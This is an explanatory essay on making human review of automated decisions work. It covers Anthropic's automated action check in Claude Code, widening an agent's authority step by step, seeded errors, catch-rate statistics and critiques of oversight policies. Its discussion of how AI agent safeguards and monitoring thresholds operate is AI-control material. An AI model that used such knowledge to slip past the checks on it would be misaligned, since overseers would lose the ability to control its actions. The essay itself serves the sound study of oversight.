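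The software may leave out a dangerous command, which the programmer would then never see. But an imperfect selection can still be an improvement. If the software showed the programmer 89 percent of dangerous commands, the share that Anthropic's check blocked, the programmer would have to refuse only about 15 percent of those to match the testers' overall catch rate of 13.6 percent. A programmer who already refused 95 percent of dangerous commands would do worse, because they would see only 89 percent of them.

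Anthropic made the automated check the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It said in its earlier article that the check does not replace careful human review of such systems.

The new default also sets a numerical threshold for human review. When the check blocks an action, Claude usually tries a safer approach or asks the user, but after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Users see fewer prompts under this default, but more of them concern actions the check has already flagged as dangerous. If users approve these as readily as the testers did, they will undo many of the check's correct decisions.

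A system that sends fewer prompts can also give an agent more freedom gradually. Jarmak proposes widening an agent's authority over one class of action at a time. Success in one class would not count as evidence about another, and some actions would always need approval. For example, a thousand correct file edits would be a reason to stop asking about file edits, but not to let the agent send payments.

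## What makes a review point work, and how can it be tested?

Sending reviewers fewer, more important cases gives them more time for each, but they still have to use that time well. Researchers and regulators have proposed several ways to help, such as hiding the machine's answer or planting mistakes for reviewers to catch. The evidence for most of these is mixed, so an organisation also needs a way to test its own review point.

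### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Reviewers who must decide before they see the machine's answer can't simply accept it. Requiring them to decide first made no clear difference in the heart-sound trial, but it did in an earlier experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI offered suggestions, but picked out the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Sometimes the suggestion appeared at once, while in other rounds participants had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

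When the AI was wrong, participants identified the right ingredient 8 percent of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 27 percent of the time with the three designs that delayed it. Participants without AI were right 49 percent of the time on the same meals, so the delays recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy.

Across all the meals, however, people were right about as often with a delay (57 percent) as without one (56 percent). These averages imply that when the AI was right, people did slightly worse with a delay, choosing correctly about 67 percent of the time instead of 72. That gap could be chance, but *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that such designs make people rely less on correct predictions. If the same gap held in an office whose tool was wrong only 2 percent of the time, a delay would cause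 more than ten wrong decisions for each one it prevented.

*Who Goes First?* (2022) found a similar trade-off among 19 veterinary radiologists reading animal X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's findings from the start, and eight recorded their own before seeing the AI's. On the findings experts agree on most easily, those who judged first were right more often than the other group when the AI was wrong (66 percent against 62 percent) and less often when it was right (94 percent against 96 percent). Both groups averaged a little over three minutes per image. With so few radiologists, these small differences are only suggestive.

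The eight radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgements after seeing the AI's. That is a poor result if a hospital wants radiologists to learn from the AI, but a good one if it wants an independent opinion. In the latter case, the hospital could ask a third person to look at the cases where the radiologist and the AI disagree.

Results elsewhere are also inconsistent. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, clinicians diagnosed patients more accurately with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted the AI before or after forming their own view, and the order made no clear difference. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence, particularly on people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the most help.

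What reviewers are asked to think about may matter as well as when they are asked. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, reports that asking users to examine the assumptions behind the AI's plan reduced overreliance without adding mental effort. Users thought a different exercise was more helpful, so an organisation shouldn't choose between designs by asking staff which they prefer.

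### Explanations

An explanation is most likely to help if it makes checking an answer easier than working it out. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only under that condition. Suppose the benefits tool's explanation is that a claimant declared £600 for March but her payslip shows £900. An officer can check this by opening the payslip. If the explanation is only "unusual income pattern", the officer has to read the whole file to check the answer, so accepting it becomes more tempting.

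A simple explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. The 2025 EDPS paper describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in short case histories. Their choices became less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. The paper also warns that explanations usually clarify a system's routine decisions and may not reveal that a case is outside the system's competence. For example, an explanation of how the tool weighs payslips won't show an officer that the tool wasn't trained on this kind of work contract.

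### Training on known errors

The EDPS recommends showing reviewers real examples of the system's failures and teaching them how to respond. It cites research in which exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias. Training should also cover which mistakes matter most, such as missed cancers in breast screening.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, is more sceptical, citing studies in which automation bias persisted after training and even after explicit instructions to verify the system's output. The two positions are compatible, since training could reduce the bias without removing it. But training can only cover errors that the trainers know about, so better training in Michigan's wage-averaging rule would just have helped investigators confirm its mistakes faster.

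*Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds that reviewers should regularly do the task without the machine. This takes time that automation was supposed to save, but it also lets the organisation check whether its reviewers can still do the work.

### A second reviewer

Two reviewers can work in sequence, with the second confirming or challenging the first's decision, or in parallel, without knowing each other's answers. The EDPS considers the parallel arrangement less prone to bias from the first judgement.

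Even reviewers who never communicate tend to miss the same errors, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose half of the tool's errors are easy to catch and half are hard. Each of two officers misses 10 percent of the easy errors and 70 percent of the hard ones, or 40 percent overall. Both officers will miss the same error in 1 percent of easy cases (0.1 × 0.1) and 49 percent of hard ones (0.7 × 0.7), which averages 25 percent. If their misses were unrelated, that figure would be 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4).

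*Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives the general rule that the share of errors that get past both checks equals the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of those rates. The covariance measures how much the checks tend to miss the same cases, and here it is 9 percentage points. The article cites a classic experiment in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults had been unrelated.

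Showing both reviewers the machine's answer probably makes this worse. In *Who Goes First?*, radiologists who saw the AI's findings from the start agreed with one another more than radiologists who made their own judgement first. An organisation that pays for a second reviewer should therefore probably hide the machine's answer from at least one of the two reviewers.

The rule for combining their answers matters even more. If either officer can override the tool, the pair catches 75 percent of the tool's errors but makes nearly twice as many wrongful overrides as one officer. If both must agree to an override, they make fewer wrongful overrides but catch only 45 percent of the errors, which is worse than one officer alone. Some agencies have adopted a version of the stricter rule. Green mentions policies that require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for any override, and wants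 researchers to evaluate them. An officer who agrees with the tool needs neither, so these policies make agreeing easier than overriding.

### False bombs at the airport

Airport screeners who check X-ray images of baggage for weapons rarely see a real bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a passenger's bag. The software shows the screener whether they spotted the inserted image and records the result. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

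Security screening is the best-established use of seeded errors, which are known errors placed among real cases. Adding fake bombs makes targets less rare, which should help screeners find them, and a screener who misses a fake bomb finds out immediately.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied one European airport where screeners caught 88 percent of the false threats. They asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images and estimated from the ratings that 34 percent of false threats looked unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. The problem affected 65 percent of the threats placed among loose items in trays but 8 percent of those placed in bags.

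Unrealistic threats should be easier to spot, so the 88 percent probably overstates how many real threats the screeners would catch. Riz à Porta and colleagues still consider the score useful for comparing screeners, because those who do well on false threats also do well on a separate certification test. Their study measured the realism of the false threats, not whether the method makes people better at finding real bombs, which would be very hard to measure because there are so few.

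A benefits office could run a similar test with copies of old files in which the tool wrongly stopped a payment. If the officer approved one of these decisions, the software would have to cancel it automatically, or the test could cut off a real family's income.

### Measuring a review point

An organisation may be able to use its existing records to calculate the maximum share of a tool's errors that its reviewers caught. Suppose a tool errs in 2 percent of 5,000 cases, and reviewers check every case and override 5. The tool made 100 errors and the reviewers corrected at most 5, so they caught at most 5 percent. If some of the overrides changed correct decisions, the reviewers caught fewer.

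Someone other than the reviewers has to estimate the error rate, for example by independently rechecking randomly chosen cases. If a recheck of 500 cases found 10 errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 3.6 percent. Even at 1 percent, 5,000 cases would contain 50 errors, so 5 overrides would mean a catch rate of at most 10 percent. The recheckers also need to judge the cases correctly. Staff who applied Michigan's averaging rule would have marked the errors it caused as correct decisions.

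The ceiling isn't useful if overrides are common. With 150 overrides and 100 errors, the reviewers might have caught every error or none.

Seeded errors give an estimate in place of a ceiling. Suppose the office plants 200 and its reviewers catch 130, or 65 percent. A different set of 200 would have given a slightly different result, so the office should also calculate a range. The usual approximation for a 95 percent interval is

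r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

where r is the share caught and n is the number of seeded errors. Here the margin is 6.6 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 58 to 72 percent. With only 50 seeded errors, the margin would be about 13 points.

An office can use the same method to test whether a remedy has worked. If it plants 200 errors before adding a second reviewer and 200 afterwards, a change of less than about nine percentage points in the share caught could easily be due to chance.

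The office should be much more careful about judging individuals. If 20 officers each receive 10 of the seeded errors, an officer who would catch 65 percent in the long run has about a one in ten chance of catching four or fewer. Among 20 equally good officers, about two would score that low by chance. The formula also treats each seeded error as an independent test, so the real uncertainty is larger if a few officers handled most of them.

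The number of seeded errors can change the result, because people tend to catch more errors when errors are common. Adding 200 to a batch of 5,000 cases would raise the share of errors from 2 percent to almost 6. Spreading the same 200 over 60,000 cases would raise it only to about 2.3 percent.

The office also needs to measure wrongful overrides, which requires a sample of cases where the tool is known to be right. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting both corrections and changes from right to wrong. In an experiment it describes, 20 operators made the right biopsy recommendation 69.8 percent of the time before seeing the AI's advice and 69.2 percent afterwards. Those averages could result from operators ignoring the AI or from its good and bad advice cancelling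 out.

### What seeded errors cannot show

Seeded errors test only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant, so a reviewer who spots them may still miss the mistakes the tool actually makes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes checking for this by dividing the miss rate on the tool's own errors by the miss rate on seeded ones.

Suppose the office rechecks a random sample of 2,000 of the tool's decisions and finds 40 errors, 28 of which an officer had approved. The officers missed 70 percent of the real errors but only 35 percent of the seeded ones, so the ratio is 2. The article treats a ratio above 1 as a sign that the checker and the machine tend to fail on the same cases. It could also mean that the seeded errors were too obvious. Either way, the 65 percent catch rate for seeded errors is much too high an estimate for real ones, and 30 percent is closer.

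A seeded error that reaches an officer also can't show how many real errors the threshold failed to send, how much harm those errors did, or whether an officer who kept finding mistakes would report that the tool had broken. People may learn to recognise the test, too. Riz à Porta and colleagues worry that screeners could start looking for badly inserted images instead of weapons.

### What reviewers need

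The 2025 EDPS paper takes four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a way to intervene, enough information to judge the decision, real freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes Sterz and colleagues' third condition as self-control, which a reviewer can lose through tiredness. The EDPS adds that the organisation must provide enough time and training, and that reviewers must not fear open or unspoken consequences for overriding the system.

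*Builder, Defender, Breaker* pairs similar conditions with things an organisation can measure. The checks on competence, time, information and authority in this table follow its suggestions. The EDPS paper doesn't give a measure for freedom from penalty, but comparing appraisals would be one way to check it.

| Condition | What the reviewer needs | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The ability to do the task without the machine | Catch rate on seeded errors when working unaided |
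| Time | Longer than a competent review takes | Typical review time and queue length, compared with the time available |
| Information | The evidence and the machine's uncertainty | An audit of decision records for missing items |
| Authority | The power to override or stop the system | How long it takes to stop the system in a drill |
| Freedom from penalty | No cost for a justified override | Whether staff who override more get worse appraisals |

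These conditions are more convincing as minimum requirements than as a guarantee that review will work. A clerk whose manager forbids overrides can't correct anything. But the medically trained participants in the heart-sound trial could reject the program's advice and still missed 42 percent of its errors in the final block.

Reviewers also need a task they can do. Faas and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every mark and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline marks or the AI's known weaknesses, and wanted a clearer idea of what they were responsible for.

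Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so an organisation can't establish effectiveness just by checking that the conditions are met. They also distinguish three groups: people who review individual cases, people who monitor the system's results over days or weeks and can have it retrained, and people who enforce the rules. This division would help when a tool is failing. Most participants in the heart-sound trial never reported that the program was getting worse, but someone monitoring the override rate across all of them might have noticed.

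The EDPS paper describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux, called institutionalised distrust, to design oversight on the assumption that reviewers will fail. Organisations would justify their use of a system in writing, rotate overseers, involve several people in decisions and publish test results. The EDPS cautions that this might not work where the organisation's norms are biased, because people who share a bias can agree with one another.

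### Green's case against oversight rules

Of the 41 policies in the survey, 20 restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that even with better-designed review, people can't reliably provide the protection that any of these policies assume, so the policies do harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to use.

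One of Green's examples is a Wisconsin case about COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The state's supreme court knew of concerns about errors and bias, but allowed judges to consider the score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence in this case because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score that never changes a sentence is pointless, and that if it does change sentences, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

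Green also argues that these policies shift blame from the people who choose a system to the people who operate it. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The detective should have investigated properly, but the chief and the companies that supplied the software had far more control over whether anyone used it.

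Green proposes instead that, before adopting a system, the agency justify it in writing and show by experiment that people can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. Developers would test the system on members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then on the professionals who would use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report, and the agency would keep monitoring the system afterwards. The EDPS paper draws on Green's work and likewise recommends public evaluation and approval before an organisation deploys a system.

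Before introducing the tool, the benefits office would have to run a trial to measure what share of the tool's errors officers catch. The usual order is to introduce the tool, promise that officers will check it, and measure their catch rate later, perhaps after two years. If officers caught 30 percent of errors in the trial, the public would know this before the tool stopped anyone's payment.

### Replies to Green

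The evidence is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. People who checked an AI's bird identifications corrected at least 63 percent of its errors, and Green cites a study in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. Even an unreliable reviewer can prevent enough harm to justify the review. This is a good argument against abolishing human review, which Green doesn't propose. The variation in results also strengthens the case for testing each system.

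A stronger objection is that proof takes time. If officers working without the tool make more mistakes than the tool does, a two-year delay harms claimants too. A short laboratory trial also can't reproduce months of work in which errors are rare. Green's proposal partly allows for this, since it lets a trustworthy algorithm work mostly by itself on decisions that need little discretion. An office could also start with a small pilot in which people recheck every decision, though that is expensive.

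Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that oversight depends on relationships between people as well as on how one person interacts with a machine. An officer who can ask a colleague about a strange file, tell the developers about a recurring fault or talk to the claimant may catch errors that a lone participant in an experiment would miss. Banks draws on sociology and doesn't measure the effect, but an office could do so by having some officers discuss seeded cases with colleagues and others work alone.

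Human involvement can also be valuable for reasons largely unrelated to the catch rate. A claimant who appeals can tell an officer about an illness or a misdirected letter the tool had no record of, and can get a reason for the decision. A court can ask an official why the office used the tool. The EDPS recommends clear appeal mechanisms and wants organisations to look for patterns in complaints, so that one person's appeal can lead to a correction for others.

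This is a good argument for appeals and for having someone who answers for the system, but a weaker one for making a clerk confirm every decision. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that accountability requires a person with the authority to decide what the system is supposed to do and to stop it. That person doesn't have to approve each action. A clerk who signs 300 files an hour has almost none of that authority and may still get the blame.

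Appeals also can't replace checking. Green points out that they burden people whom the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to appeal. In Michigan, the agency reversed 85 percent of the fraud findings that the computer had made alone, although none of the accused in those cases had appealed. The lack of appeals was therefore not evidence that the findings were sound.
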